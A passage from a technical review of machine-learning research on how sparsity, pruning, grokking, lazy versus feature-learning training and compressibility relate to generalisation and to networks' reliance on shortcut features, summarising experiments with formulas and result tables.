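They then traced these few neurons back through training. Until shortly before the jump, their weights were about as large as those of the other neurons. Their weights then grew rapidly, while the neurons that had dominated during memorisation died out. At the jump, the few neurons alone began to reproduce the full network's test-set answers, and the remaining neurons became worse at doing so. Merrill and colleagues describe this as a competition between a dense subnetwork that generalises poorly and a sparse one that generalises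 well.

Eight neurons are enough, one for each possible pattern of the three bits. Merrill and colleagues also found a way to do it with six, and they suspect that their networks use something similar to one of these two solutions. Neither is the smallest. If $X$ is the sum of the three bits, the formula

$$1 + 2\max(0, X-1) - \max(0, X+1) - \max(0, -X-1)$$

gives the right label with only four neurons, one of which always has an activation of 1. For $X = 3$ it gives $1 + 4 - 4 - 0 = 1$, and for $X = 1$ it gives $1 + 0 - 2 - 0 = -1$. None of the five networks found this solution, so even a very sparse trained network can use more neurons than the rule requires.

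### Does sparsity cause grokking?

When a network becomes sparse as it starts to generalise, the sparsity may not be the cause. Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, tested this with the lottery ticket procedure. They trained a network on the clock addition task, with numbers from 0 to 66, until it had generalised, then pruned 60% of its weights. The resulting ticket's training and test accuracy rose almost together. Tickets taken before the original network had generalised never fully generalised.

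The tickets had fewer weights than the original network and a smaller total weight magnitude, so Minegishi and colleagues tested each difference separately. Dense networks with their starting weights scaled down to match the ticket generalised much more slowly than the ticket. Networks pruned by the same share before training, with SNIP, GraSP or other methods, did worse than the ordinary dense network. So sparsity alone doesn't produce the speed-up, and it matters which weights survive. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the surviving weights came from a network that had already solved the task.

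In another experiment, they took a network that had only memorised its training data, froze its weights and used gradient descent to choose which ones to delete, a method called edge-popup. Test accuracy reached 92% after 2,000 passes through the data, so the memorising network already contained a subnetwork that mostly generalised. But choosing among many thousands of weights is itself a form of training, and ordinary training with weight decay reached 100% sooner.

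Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, measured the effective rank of weights instead of activations. Their 29 small transformers all memorised the training data within 250 steps but took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to reach 95% test accuracy. The effective rank of one weight matrix fell fastest an average of about 900 steps after the model reached 95%, however late that was. The fall began while test accuracy was still rising, though accuracy had already passed 10% in all but one run. After the early effects of weight decay, the rank fell by about 60% in these runs, compared with 15% to 23% in runs that memorised the data and never generalised.

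If low rank caused grokking, imposing it from the start should make grokking happen sooner. Limiting the same matrix to 32 directions, well above the 13 that the final solution needs, made almost no difference. Limits of 24 and 16 delayed grokking and made some runs fail. Limits on the input matrix stopped 15 of 20 runs from grokking at all. Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a signature of grokking rather than its cause. A hard limit could also interfere with early learning, so a gentler pressure towards low rank might still help, although a penalty on rank delayed grokking in another of their networks.

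Each limit on a matrix's rank was imposed by writing the matrix as a product of two smaller ones, which changes how gradient descent behaves. In one network, rewriting the matrix this way without limiting its rank made grokking seven to eight times faster. Comparing the limited networks only with ordinary ones would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that low rank speeds up grokking.

A network can also grok without concentrating its work in a few neurons. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained a network on the addition task with weight decay and Adam, a common version of gradient descent. By the participation ratio of the sizes of the neurons' outgoing weights, the network effectively used about 154 of the 256 neurons in its first hidden layer. When they trained it again, rescaling the gradient of every neuron in that layer to the same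 length at each step, it effectively used 254. Both networks used the same wave-based method of addition, and they reached test accuracies of 99.8% and 97.6%, respectively.

This happens because weight decay shrinks every neuron, and a neuron survives only if its gradient is large enough to offset the shrinkage. When the gradients are equal, all the neurons stay in use. The number of neurons in use, and so the number that can be pruned, therefore depends on the training method as well as the task. Sager and colleagues could delete 62% of the first network's neurons, starting with those with the smallest outgoing weights, before test accuracy fell below 90%, but only 20% of the second's. The small difference in starting accuracy may explain some of this gap. But in networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, both versions started at 99.8%, and pruning could shrink the layer to an average of 143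 neurons in the first version and only to 1,692 in the second.

The unused neurons were still useful for learning something new. Networks with unused neurons learned subtraction in 640 passes through the data, while networks that used nearly all their neurons took 1,540 and networks trained from scratch took 1,410. But the networks that used nearly all their neurons were more accurate after random deletions.

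Weight decay could explain why sparsity and grokking so often occur together, because it removes both idle neurons and memorised solutions. *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025) reports that a network trained without weight decay neither became sparser nor grokked. However, grokking doesn't always require weight decay. One of Mehendale and Chopra's networks grokked without it, and *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes a model in which delayed generalisation can persist without it. Sometimes only the sparse part of a network generalises late. *MINAR* (2026) studied a network that learned the Bellman-Ford algorithm for finding shortest paths, with a penalty that favours sparse weights. The full network did well on new data after about 1,000 passes through the training data, but the circuit that would remain after pruning took about 3,000. The penalty seems to have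 made a solution that already generalised sparser.

### Lazy training and feature learning

According to Leon's review of the field, Kumar and colleagues proposed another explanation of grokking in 2024, in which a network first fits its training data using hidden features close to its random starting ones, and generalises later, once it has learned features that suit the task. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) describes mathematically how weight decay can drive this change in features after memorisation.

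Researchers call the early stage the lazy regime. It is typical of networks that start with large weights, where tiny changes to many weights are enough to fit the data. The neurons go on responding to almost the same random patterns as before training. For a new input $x$, the network's output is then close to a weighted sum over the $n$ training inputs $x_i$:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\, K(x_i, x).$$

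The function $K$ is the tangent kernel. It is large when the same small change to the weights would move the outputs for both inputs in the same direction. Training only has to find the numbers $g_i$.

In the feature-learning regime, the weights start small and have to change substantially. Training turns the neurons' incoming weight vectors until they cluster around a few directions. ReLU neurons whose weight vectors point in the same direction act like a single neuron, so a very wide network can behave like a much narrower one.

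Weight decay helps to explain the clustering. If a ReLU neuron's incoming weights have length $a$ and its outgoing weight is $b$, its effect on the output is proportional to $c = ab$. Weight decay penalises $a^2 + b^2$, which is at least $2|c|$. Once training has made $a$ and $|b|$ equal, the total penalty is proportional to the sum of $|c|$ over all neurons. Fitting $n$ training examples exactly sets $n$ linear conditions on the values of $c$, and at most $n$ of those values need to be nonzero to minimise the penalty. *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues, 2022) uses an argument of this kind, and also reports such sparse solutions without weight decay when the starting weights were small enough.

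### Smooth targets need many neurons

The same paper shows that learning features can make a network worse. The simplest example is a target that equals 1 everywhere on a circle. A neuron without an added constant, pointing towards angle $\theta_j$, outputs $\max(0, \cos(x - \theta_j))$ at angle $x$. No finite number of these neurons adds up to an exactly constant function, because each neuron's output bends sharply at two points. With four evenly spaced neurons, the best-scaled sum varies by about 17% above and below its middle value, compared with 4% for eight neurons and 1% for 16. Doubling the number of neurons thus reduces the squared error about sixteenfold.

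Petrini and colleagues worked out how fast the squared error falls with the number of training examples when the inputs lie on a sphere in $d$ dimensions. The error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-\beta}$, with

$$\beta_{\text{lazy}} = \frac{\min\{2(d-1)+2,\; 2\nu_t\}}{d-1}, \qquad \beta_{\text{feature}} = \frac{\min\{(d-1)+3,\; 2\nu_t\}}{d-1},$$

where $\nu_t$ is larger for smoother targets. The lazy exponent is for the tangent kernel.

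On the surface of an ordinary ball ($d = 3$), with a target smooth enough that $2\nu_t$ is larger than the other term in each formula, the lazy exponent is $(4+2)/2 = 3$ and the feature-learning exponent is $(2+3)/2 = 2.5$. Ten times as much data therefore cuts the error by a factor of 1,000 in the lazy regime and about 316 in the feature-learning regime. For rough targets, with $\nu_t$ at or below 2.5, the two exponents are the same. The formulas come from approximate arguments, not a full proof, but they matched simulations.

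The difference comes from where the predictions bend. On the surface of a ball, each ReLU neuron has a crease along a whole circle, like an equator. In the lazy regime, the kernel averages over neurons pointing in all directions, which smooths out the creases and leaves irregularities only at isolated points. This explanation fits the case $d = 2$, the edge of a disc, where a crease is also just a pair of points and both exponents are 4.

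Petrini and colleagues then trained fully connected networks, in which every neuron in the first layer receives every pixel, on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small photographs. On all three datasets, lazy networks made fewer errors than feature-learning ones. Slightly stretching or bending a picture rarely changes its label, so it should have little effect on a good classifier's output. Petrini and colleagues measured how much the output changed when a distortion moved each pixel by about one position, relative to how much it changed when they added random noise of the same size. By this measure, the lazy networks were consistently less sensitive to distortion. This fits the theory, although it doesn't prove that sparse features caused the feature-learning networks' extra errors.

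Feature learning also helped these networks by making them less sensitive to irrelevant pixels at the edges of the picture, but this benefit was too small to make up for the harm. The benefit should be much larger when most inputs are irrelevant, as in the parity task, where 37 of the 40 bits have no effect on the label. Feature learning usually improves convolutional networks. Petrini and colleagues leave open why sparse features make those networks less sensitive to distortions instead of more.

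### Pruning when some labels are wrong

Pruning forces a network to be sparse whether or not the target suits it. In *Sparse Double Descent* (He, Xie and colleagues, 2022), the researchers gave 20% to 80% of the training images the wrong labels. They then pruned image classifiers, mostly with the lottery ticket procedure, removing 20% of the remaining weights in each round. Test accuracy went through four stages:

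1. With light pruning, it hardly changed.
2. With more pruning, it fell, although the network still fitted its training labels, including the wrong ones.
3. At high sparsity, usually above 90%, it rose again, often well above the dense network's accuracy.
4. With almost no weights left, it collapsed.

With more wrong labels, the fall came earlier and the best accuracy came at a higher sparsity. This makes sense if memorising wrong labels takes more weights than learning the real categories. Pruning would then help once the network is too small to memorise the wrong labels but still large enough to learn the categories.

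Test accuracy also fell and then recovered when He and colleagues deleted weights at random, so the pattern doesn't depend on finding the important weights. It also appeared when they changed the retraining method, but not when all the labels were correct. The fall was much smaller when they recorded the best test accuracy reached during training instead of the final accuracy, so much of the damage seems to come late in training, after the networks have had time to memorise the wrong labels.

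They suggest that test accuracy falls because moderately pruned networks end up further from their starting weights. On handwritten digits, this distance peaked where test accuracy was worst. On small photographs, however, the worst networks were no further from their starting weights than the dense ones, so distance can't be the whole explanation.

In another test, the pruned networks got their deleted weights back and continued training. They began to memorise the wrong labels and lost accuracy on new images, which suggests that the limit on their size had prevented this. Relaxing a limit doesn't always reduce accuracy, though. *Joint Training Across Multiple Activation Sparsity Regimes* (Wang, 2026) reports that, in single runs with correct labels, accuracy was highest after a top-$k$ limit on activations was relaxed.

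As with GoogLeNet earlier, some of the benefit may come from the extra training involved in pruning in rounds. *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* (Jin, Carbin and colleagues, 2022) separated this from the effect of having fewer weights. The study pruned VGG-16, an image classifier, and gave a second copy the same repeated training without removing any weights. When the training labels were correct, the second copy did as well on new images as every pruned version with more than 1% of its weights left, so the extra training could account for the whole improvement from pruning.

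When some of the labels were wrong, extra training without pruning could not match the benefit of pruning. Pruning VGG-16 to the best level reduced its test error by 5.2%, 16.1% and 34.6% when 15%, 30% and 60% of the labels were wrong, respectively. A copy that kept all its weights and was trained for longer did 3.6% to 34.2% worse than the pruned network. Unlike the dense network, the pruned one fitted the correct labels much better than the wrong ones.

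When there were wrong labels, narrower dense networks without extra training came within 2.1% of the pruned networks' test error, so the protection against wrong labels seems to come mostly from having fewer weights. With correct labels, narrower networks usually did worse than pruned ones, as we would expect if pruning's benefit in that case comes from the extra training.

Jin, Carbin and colleagues also found that some lightly pruned networks fitted the wrong labels slightly better than the dense network did. So extra training may contribute to the early fall in test accuracy that He and colleagues found. It is unlikely to be the main reason, because in most of their experiments they reset the surviving weights to near their starting values in each round.

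A very sparse network can still memorise its training data. In *Pruning Before Training May Improve Generalization, Provably*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2023) study networks pruned before training. Up to a certain level, removing more weights improves their theoretical guarantee for generalisation. But they also prove that when too many weights are removed, the network fits the training data only by memorising noise and does no better than guessing on new data.

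### Corrupted images

All these tests used new images of the same kind as the training images. Results on corrupted images, such as those with added noise, blur or weather effects, depend much more on the pruning method. *A Winning Hand* (Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding by Hooker and colleagues that gradual pruning lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted images by as much as 40%, although accuracy on clean images stayed high. To see whether this was a general problem, Diffenderfer's team compared six pruning methods on five image classifiers, removing between 50% and 95% of the weights and testing on 15 kinds of corruption.

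| Method | What happens to the weights | Accuracy on corrupted images, compared with the dense network |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | One round of pruning after training, then more training | Lower, especially after heavy pruning |
| Gradual pruning | Pruning throughout training | Lower, especially after heavy pruning |
| Weight rewinding | Rounds of pruning, with survivors reset to early values | Moderately higher |
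| Learning-rate rewinding | Rounds of pruning, with survivors kept and the learning-rate schedule repeated | Moderately higher |
| Edge-popup | Selection among random starting weights, without training them | Substantially higher |
| Biprop | The same kind of selection, with only two possible weight values | Substantially higher |

So sparsity by itself doesn't make a network fragile, since networks with the same share of weights removed could do better or worse than the dense one. The rewinding methods train a network many times, and the VGG-16 results suggest that the repeated training could explain part of their advantage. This is less likely to explain the results of edge-popup and biprop, which never train the weights in the usual way. These two methods sometimes did slightly worse than the dense network on clean images but better on corrupted ones. With heavy pruning, they did better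 on corrupted images when the original network was larger, perhaps because it had more random weights to choose from.

Testing a network on corrupted images may not reveal whether it relies on shortcuts. A blurred cow is usually still on grass, so a network that uses the background to recognise cows could do well on this kind of test.

### Sparse in which units?

A sparse solution helps when the target is sparse in the units that the network uses, and a simple target may not be. The parity of three bits in a 40-bit input is sparse in this sense, because six or eight neurons can compute it and the other bits don't matter. The constant function on a circle is very simple to describe, but it isn't sparse. ReLU neurons without bias terms can only approximate it, and adding neurons always improves the approximation.

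The relevant units may also be directions rather than neurons. In the addition task, for example, a network can spread the waves over 154 neurons or 254.

Even the number of directions a network needs depends on what it has to output. After grokking, Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, which only had to give the correct answer the highest score, needed just 8 to 13 directions in each of the main weight matrices to keep their outputs within 10% of the original. The researchers also trained a simpler network to output exactly 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the other 96. It generalised perfectly too, but its first layer needed 122 to 127 of its 128 directions to keep the outputs equally close. This target contains every possible frequency in equal strength, so leaving out one changes the outputs by about 14%. When the simpler network only had to give the correct answer the highest score,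 it needed 70 to 81 directions.

Soon after grokking, the outputs of the network with exact targets depended on as many of its first layer's directions as before. Judged by test accuracy, though, the network seemed to have become much more compressible, because it needed only 65 of those directions to keep 99% of its accuracy, compared with about 110 just before grokking. The number fell because the correct answer now led by a wider margin, so larger errors in the outputs no longer changed the prediction.

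## Shortcut features and attempts to prune them away

In the parity and addition tasks, only one rule worked on both the training data and new data. But a network can learn to label a photograph of a cow in a field from either the animal or the grass. When both features predict the label in training, networks often rely on the one that is easier to learn. Researchers have tried to prevent this by deleting the part of the network that computes the easier feature.

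### One easy feature among many hard ones

Shah and colleagues built artificial inputs of 50 numbers each. In one dataset, the first number is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single threshold separates the classes. Each of the other 49 numbers falls into one of five bands that alternate between the classes, so separating them with one of these numbers takes four thresholds. Any one of the 50 numbers is enough to label every example correctly. They also rotated the dataset at random, so no feature lined up with a single input of the network.

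To see which features a trained network used, they shuffled some of them across the test examples. Shuffling the easy feature left the network no better than chance. When they shuffled all 49 hard features at once, the network still separated the classes perfectly, and its confidence didn't change. If it had used the hard features even as supporting evidence, its confidence should have dropped, because they now often contradicted the easy one.

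The result was the same for several types of network and still held with 249 hard features and one easy one. The networks had enough neurons and data to learn the hard features. When Shah and colleagues removed the easy feature, the networks learned the hard ones perfectly from the same number of examples.

In another test, each image had a handwritten digit above a small photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image classifiers relied only on the digit, although one, GoogLeNet, could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. Weight decay and dropout (switching off random neurons during training) didn't change this. Neither did averaging several networks, because they all used the same feature.

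This preference can reduce accuracy even on ordinary test data. In a noisier dataset, the easy feature was uninformative for a tenth of the examples, so a network using only that feature could classify at most 95% correctly. Each hard feature still predicted every label correctly. The networks nevertheless used only the easy feature and scored about 95% on new examples. They scored 98% to 100% on the training examples, so they must have memorised many of the ambiguous ones instead of using a hard feature.

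All of these datasets contain planted features that differ greatly in difficulty, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the same happens more widely.

### How a few neurons come to govern the output

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, explain how a few features can take over a network with one hidden layer and very small starting weights. At first, the network's output is close to zero for every input. Every training example then has about the same influence on the weights, and the neurons hardly affect each other. For a neuron whose incoming weights point in direction $v$, the important quantity is

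$$G(v) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \max(0,\, v\cdot x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is a training input, $y_i$ is its label (+1 or −1) and $v$ has length 1. $G$ is large and positive if the neuron is mostly active on examples labelled +1, and large and negative if it is mostly active on the others.

The neuron's weights grow exponentially, at a rate equal to the size of $G$, if its outgoing weight has the matching sign. Small differences in $G$ therefore become large differences in weight. A neuron that grows at 80% of the fastest neuron's rate grows about 250-fold while the fastest grows 1,000-fold. By the time the fastest has grown a million-fold, it has grown about 16 times as much as the slower one.

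Each neuron also turns towards directions where $G$ is more extreme. Suppose an input has two features. The first equals the label. The second is 0 when the label is −1, and either 1 or −1, with equal probability, when the label is +1. Either feature determines the label, but the second is harder to use because it needs two thresholds. A neuron that reads only the first has $G = 1/4$, and one that reads only the second has $G = 1/8$. $G$ increases throughout the turn from the second feature to the first, so a neuron with a positive outgoing weight that starts by reading only the second will end up reading only the first.

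Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that, if a network's starting weights are small enough, neurons pointing in a few directions dominate its output early in training. They call these neurons prominent. The other neurons stay too small to affect the output much. The number of these directions depends on the data, not on the number of neurons.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, describe the end of training for an infinitely wide network. They assume that a single threshold on one feature, $x_1$, separates the classes, that no other feature has this property, and that the features are independent of each other within each class. If training in the feature-learning regime converges, and some technical conditions hold, the network becomes equivalent to just two neurons. Up to a constant factor, its output is

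$$\max(0,\, 1 + \gamma x_1) - \max(0,\, 1 - \gamma x_1),$$

where $\gamma$ is the smallest distance of $x_1$ from the threshold. The other features don't appear in the formula, however many there are and however well they predict the label.

Both results imply that wide networks should be easy to prune. Tsoy and Konstantinov trained a network with 4,096 hidden neurons on points in four clusters, with opposite clusters sharing a label. After training, almost all the neurons pointed in one of four directions. Deleting a random half of them should roughly halve the contribution from each direction, so the sign of the output, which decides the label, would rarely change.

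But this dataset has no shortcut, and the four directions make up the correct rule. The theory therefore predicts that a network can be heavily pruned whenever a few directions are enough to fit the training data, whether they correspond to a core feature or a spurious one.

### Narrow reliance without low rank

Effective rank can fail to detect that a network relies on only a few directions. Morwani and colleagues froze a large image classifier trained on ImageNet and trained a small network of 100 hidden neurons on its 2,048 outputs. To measure how many directions the small network used, they combined two pictures, taking a few directions from one and the rest from the other. If the prediction followed the first picture, the network relied on those few directions.

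Three directions were enough for a network trained on Waterbirds in the feature-learning regime to keep nearly all its accuracy. Replacing everything outside those directions with values from another picture lowered accuracy only from 91.9% to 91.5%. The effective rank of the first layer's weights also fell sharply during training.

Morwani and colleagues then trained the network in the lazy regime, where the effective rank stayed high throughout. The network still relied on very few directions. On Waterbirds, six directions were enough for 89.7% accuracy, compared with 90.5% for the full network. On images that combined a digit and a photograph, two were enough for 99.5%, compared with 99.7%. The researchers could not identify these directions from the weights and had to search for them using the labels. Judging by rank alone, one would have greatly overestimated how many directions the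 lazy network used.

Relying on a few directions doesn't prove that a network uses a shortcut, because a linear classifier with two classes always uses exactly one direction. The three directions found on Waterbirds could represent the bird, the background or a mixture of the two.

A harder feature can also remain in the activations but become very faint. Tsoy and Konstantinov trained an image classifier on ten kinds of photograph, each paired with its own digit. They then trained a simple linear classifier to identify the photograph's class from the last layer's activations, using images that paired photographs and digits at random. Its accuracy peaked at about 45%, compared with about 90% for a network trained only on the photographs. With a mild penalty on large weights, its accuracy fell by about eight points between 64 and 256 passes through the data. Without the penalty, accuracy did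 not drop, but the linear classifier's weights became much larger. This suggests that the activations still contained information about the photograph, but that it accounted for less and less of their variation. Compressing the layer to its strongest directions would probably remove this information first.

### When the harder feature pays for itself

These theories of two-layer networks explain little about how the amount of data affects which feature a network relies on. Marty and colleagues' formula from the first section addresses this, because it adds the bits needed to describe a rule to the bits needed to correct its mistakes.

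Suppose a shortcut takes 50 bits to describe and is wrong on 10% of the training examples. Someone who sends the labels using this shortcut must also send which ones are wrong. With the best possible code, this costs

$$0.1\log_2\frac{1}{0.1} + 0.9\log_2\frac{1}{0.9} \approx 0.469$$

bits per label. Suppose the core rule takes 2,000 bits and is never wrong.

| Training examples | Total with the shortcut | Total with the core rule |
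|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 519 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 4,160 | 2,001 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 10,000 | 4,740 bits | 2,000 bits |

The core rule takes 1,950 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.469 bits per example, so its total description length is shorter only above about 4,160 examples. If the shortcut were wrong on only 1% of examples, that threshold would rise to about 24,100. If the shortcut were never wrong, the core rule's total would always be longer, which is consistent with the networks that used only the easy feature when every feature predicted the label perfectly.

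In the noisy dataset of Shah and colleagues, the networks had enough data to learn the hard features when the easy one was missing. When it was present, though, the easy feature left only a tenth of the labels undetermined, at one bit each, so a hard feature would save only 0.1 bits per example. If describing the hard feature took more bits than that per example, an ideal learner would also have kept the easy one.

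Marty and colleagues estimate the length of a rule's description from how quickly a network learns it. They train networks on more and more examples and record how many more bits each new label takes than it would with a fully trained network. If each of the first 100 labels takes an extra half bit and later ones take none, the rule's description is 50 bits long. If the extra half bit continues for 4,000 labels, the description is 2,000 bits long. To isolate one feature, they shuffle all the others. This measure depends on how much data the network needs, not on how many weights it has, and the experiments didn't include pruning.

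They tested the theory with small networks that judged whether a handwritten digit was 5 or higher. In one experiment, the digit's shape always indicated the right label, and its colour did so in 75% of pictures. Networks trained on few pictures relied mostly on colour, and those trained on more relied on shape. The researchers also varied how reliable and how complex the features were. Across these versions, the amount of data at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976 with the amount the theory predicted.

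The networks used the features in the order the theory predicted, but switched between them more gradually, because a network can use both for a while. Since the predictions came from the learning curves of similar networks, the result shows that one can predict which feature a network will use from how fast it learns each one separately and how well each one predicts the label, but not that networks are ideal compressors in general.

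### When more data hurts

In a second experiment by Marty and colleagues, more data eventually made networks less reliable. The digit gave the right label in only 85% of pictures. Colour alone was useless, because red meant "5 or higher" in half of the pictures and "below 5" in the other half. Each picture also had one of 100 small watermarks, 50 for each half. A network that memorised which half each watermark belonged to could combine this with the colour to get every label right.

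With a moderate amount of data, the networks relied mainly on the digit. With more data, they switched to a rule based on the watermarks and colour, which would fail in new conditions where the watermarks no longer showed what the colours meant. The digit rule uses about 0.61 more bits per label than the watermark rule, so it takes about 1,640 examples to offset every 1,000 extra bits needed to describe the watermark rule. As the theory predicts, the switch came later when there were more watermarks and earlier when the digits were less reliable.

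More data can hurt in this way only if the core feature does not perfectly predict the training labels, as may happen when people mislabel some examples. If the digit had always matched the label, the watermarks would not have helped to predict it.

### Searching for a subnetwork without the shortcut

Ordinary pruning is unlikely to remove a shortcut, since it keeps the weights that support accuracy on ordinary data. In *Can Subnetwork Structure be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) searched for a part of the network that works without the shortcut. They trained a network on coloured images of digits in which colour was a spurious feature. They then used gradient descent to learn a mask, which sets some weights to zero and keeps the rest.

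The biased network contained a subnetwork that recognised the digits when colour no longer helped. But Zhang and colleagues found it by using examples in which colour and digit had the same relationship as in the test data. Anyone who has such examples has already identified the problem, or at least collected data that reveal it.

It's also unclear how much of this subnetwork's ability came from the original training. As with the edge-popup method described earlier, the search itself may have built part of the digit detector by combining weights that had not previously worked together to detect digits. Running the same search on an untrained network would show how much the biased training contributed.

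Zhang and colleagues also propose a training method: train the full network, search for a good subnetwork, then retrain that subnetwork from its original starting weights. An "oracle" version uses extra information about the test conditions in the search. They motivate the method with a linear example in which the spurious feature is spread over many inputs, so a classifier that uses only a few well-chosen inputs avoids most of it. But in the cow and camel example, the shortcut probably takes fewer neurons, so a general preference for sparsity would favour the shortcut.

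Data from several sources can replace examples from the test conditions. Ashok et al., in *Learning Modular Structures That Generalize Out-of-Distribution (Student Abstract)*, learn a mask that favours features useful in more than one training domain. In the cow example, the domains might be sets of photographs from different countries, which would help only if the link between animal and background differed between those countries.

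Lottery tickets can also carry over to a new domain. In *Evaluating Lottery Tickets Under Distributional Shifts*, Desai, Zhan and Aly (2019) used reviews of one kind of product, such as books, to find tickets, then retrained them to judge whether reviews of another kind were positive. They conclude that the tickets don't simply overfit to the first domain. But this is weak evidence about shortcuts, because retraining used labelled reviews from the second domain, which would let a network replace a feature that no longer worked.

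### Low loss as a warning sign

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Optimal Substructure for Out-of-distribution Generalization via Feature-targeted Model Pruning*, tried to prune a shortcut without examples from the test conditions. A revised version, *SFP* (2023), uses the same approach, which assumes that a network's loss will quickly become low on examples where the shortcut works but stay high on bias-conflicting examples, where it fails.

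During training, the method marks examples whose loss is below a threshold. It then adds a penalty on the network's last feature maps (the activations just before the classification layer) for those examples:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{ordinary loss} + \eta \times \text{average feature activity on the marked examples}.$$

The penalty, of strength $\eta$, is meant to weaken the features that dominate the marked examples. The method also removes the weakest directions between the data and the network, so that the part of the network that handles the shortcut shrinks away.

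The images showed digits or objects on backgrounds that usually matched the label in training but were random in testing. The table gives accuracy on the test images.

| Training | Digits on colours | Objects on colours | Objects in real scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 59.2% | 27.4% |
| Subnetwork search of Zhang and colleagues | 81.0% | 60.7% | 26.7% |
| Method of Wang and colleagues | 84.3% | 61.0% | 28.4% |
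| Ordinary, on unbiased data | 94.0% | 75.8% | 45.5% |

The method of Wang and colleagues closed about 69% of the gap between ordinary training and training on unbiased data for digits, but only about 11% for objects on coloured backgrounds and 6% for objects in real scenes. The gain for real scenes was one percentage point, which, without repeated runs, could easily be due to chance. Plain colours behind digits are an unusually clean shortcut, so the results with real scenes are probably a better guide to how the method would perform on ordinary photographs.

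The method doesn't need anyone to mark which examples are biased, but its threshold depends on the share of biased examples in the training data. It also needs a fair number of examples in which the shortcut fails. In these experiments, the background was random in 20% to 40% of the training images of digits and coloured objects, and in 10% to 30% of those with real scenes. If the background always matched the label, the method could not use low loss to tell biased examples from unbiased ones.

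Low loss can have other causes too. A large, clear picture of a cow may have a low loss because the animal is easy to recognise. If the core feature is easier than the spurious one, the penalty would weaken the core feature instead.

Morwani and colleagues instead remove features from the data. They train one network, find the input directions it relies on, delete those directions from the data and train a second network on the rest. On Waterbirds, two independently trained networks shared about 97% of their mistakes, while a first network and a second trained after the deletion shared about 85%. The method needs only the ordinary labels, but it doesn't show which network relies on the bird, so someone still has to choose between the two or average them.

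### Retraining only the last layer

Removing a shortcut from the network may be unnecessary if the network has already learned the core feature. As the first section described, Kirichenko and colleagues found that networks that relied on backgrounds could often recognise the birds as well. Their remedy was to replace only the last layer and train the new one on a small set of examples in which every combination of label and spurious feature appears equally often.

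They also penalise the absolute size of the new layer's weights, which sets some to zero. This is a kind of pruning, but here balanced data determine which weights to remove. The table compares ordinary networks with the same networks after retraining. The "worst group" is the combination of label and spurious feature on which a network scores lowest.

| Task | Spurious feature | Worst group, before → after | Average accuracy, before → after |
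|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| Whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mention of a social group | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

Average accuracy fell because Kirichenko and colleagues weighted each group by its share of the training data, where the spurious feature usually helps. Accuracy on the worst groups improved about as much as it does with Group DRO, a leading method that needs a group label for every training example and gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. Much of these networks' reliance on shortcuts therefore came from how the last layer weighted the features.

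Retraining only the last layer has limits, because that layer can only use what the earlier ones provide. ImageNet classifiers often classify an object by its texture when its texture and shape disagree. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of one such classifier on images with altered textures. The share of decisions based on shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% for a network trained on those images from the start.

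The method also requires someone to know what the spurious feature is and label it in the small set. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a later method that avoids this by retraining the last layer on held-out examples weighted by their loss. Like Wang and colleagues' pruning method, it uses the loss to estimate where the shortcut fails, so it presumably also needs some examples where it does.

### Why a score without labels cannot identify a shortcut

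Last-layer retraining makes the Waterbirds network far more accurate on its worst group but leaves every earlier layer unchanged. Those layers produce the same activations as before for every picture, so their share of zeros, Hoyer sparsity and effective rank also stay the same. A score computed from these activations alone therefore can't be used to detect the improvement.

A score based on the weights would show that the last layer had changed, but not which network relied on the background. The number of zeros in the new layer depends partly on the strength of the penalty.

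A more general problem is that the same training data can fit different goals. Suppose every waterbird in the training pictures is on water and every landbird is on land. One researcher wants a network that recognises the bird, and another wants one that recognises the background. Their pictures are the same, and their labels differ only in name. If they also use the same training procedure and seed, they will get the same network.

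Every compressibility score for that network is also the same for both researchers, whether it comes from pruning, rank or description length. But if the network relies on the background, the first researcher has a shortcut and the second has the feature they wanted. The researchers can't tell which it is even from the training labels, so they need information from outside the training set, such as pictures of waterbirds on land or knowledge of what the labels are supposed to mean.

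If the training set includes a few waterbirds on land, the labels contain some of this information. Methods based on the loss are designed to use it, but a score computed without the labels cannot reflect it.

A compressibility score could still help compare networks trained on the same data if researchers already know that the shortcut is the simpler feature. Among those networks, the score might correlate with how much each one relies on the shortcut, but experiments would have to determine the direction and strength of the correlation.

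## Large learning rates, compressibility and reliance on complex features

Testing whether compressibility tracks reliance on a shortcut requires networks that share their training data but rely on the shortcut to different degrees, and changing the learning rate produces them. As noted in the first section, Barsbey and colleagues found that higher learning rates made networks both easier to prune and less dependent on spurious features. Whether prunability is a sign of robustness depends on why the two rise together.

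### How large steps make activations sparse

In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2023) studied a common pattern in training. With a high learning rate, the loss soon stops falling and stays level until the rate is lowered. Yet networks that spend longer on this plateau do better on new data.

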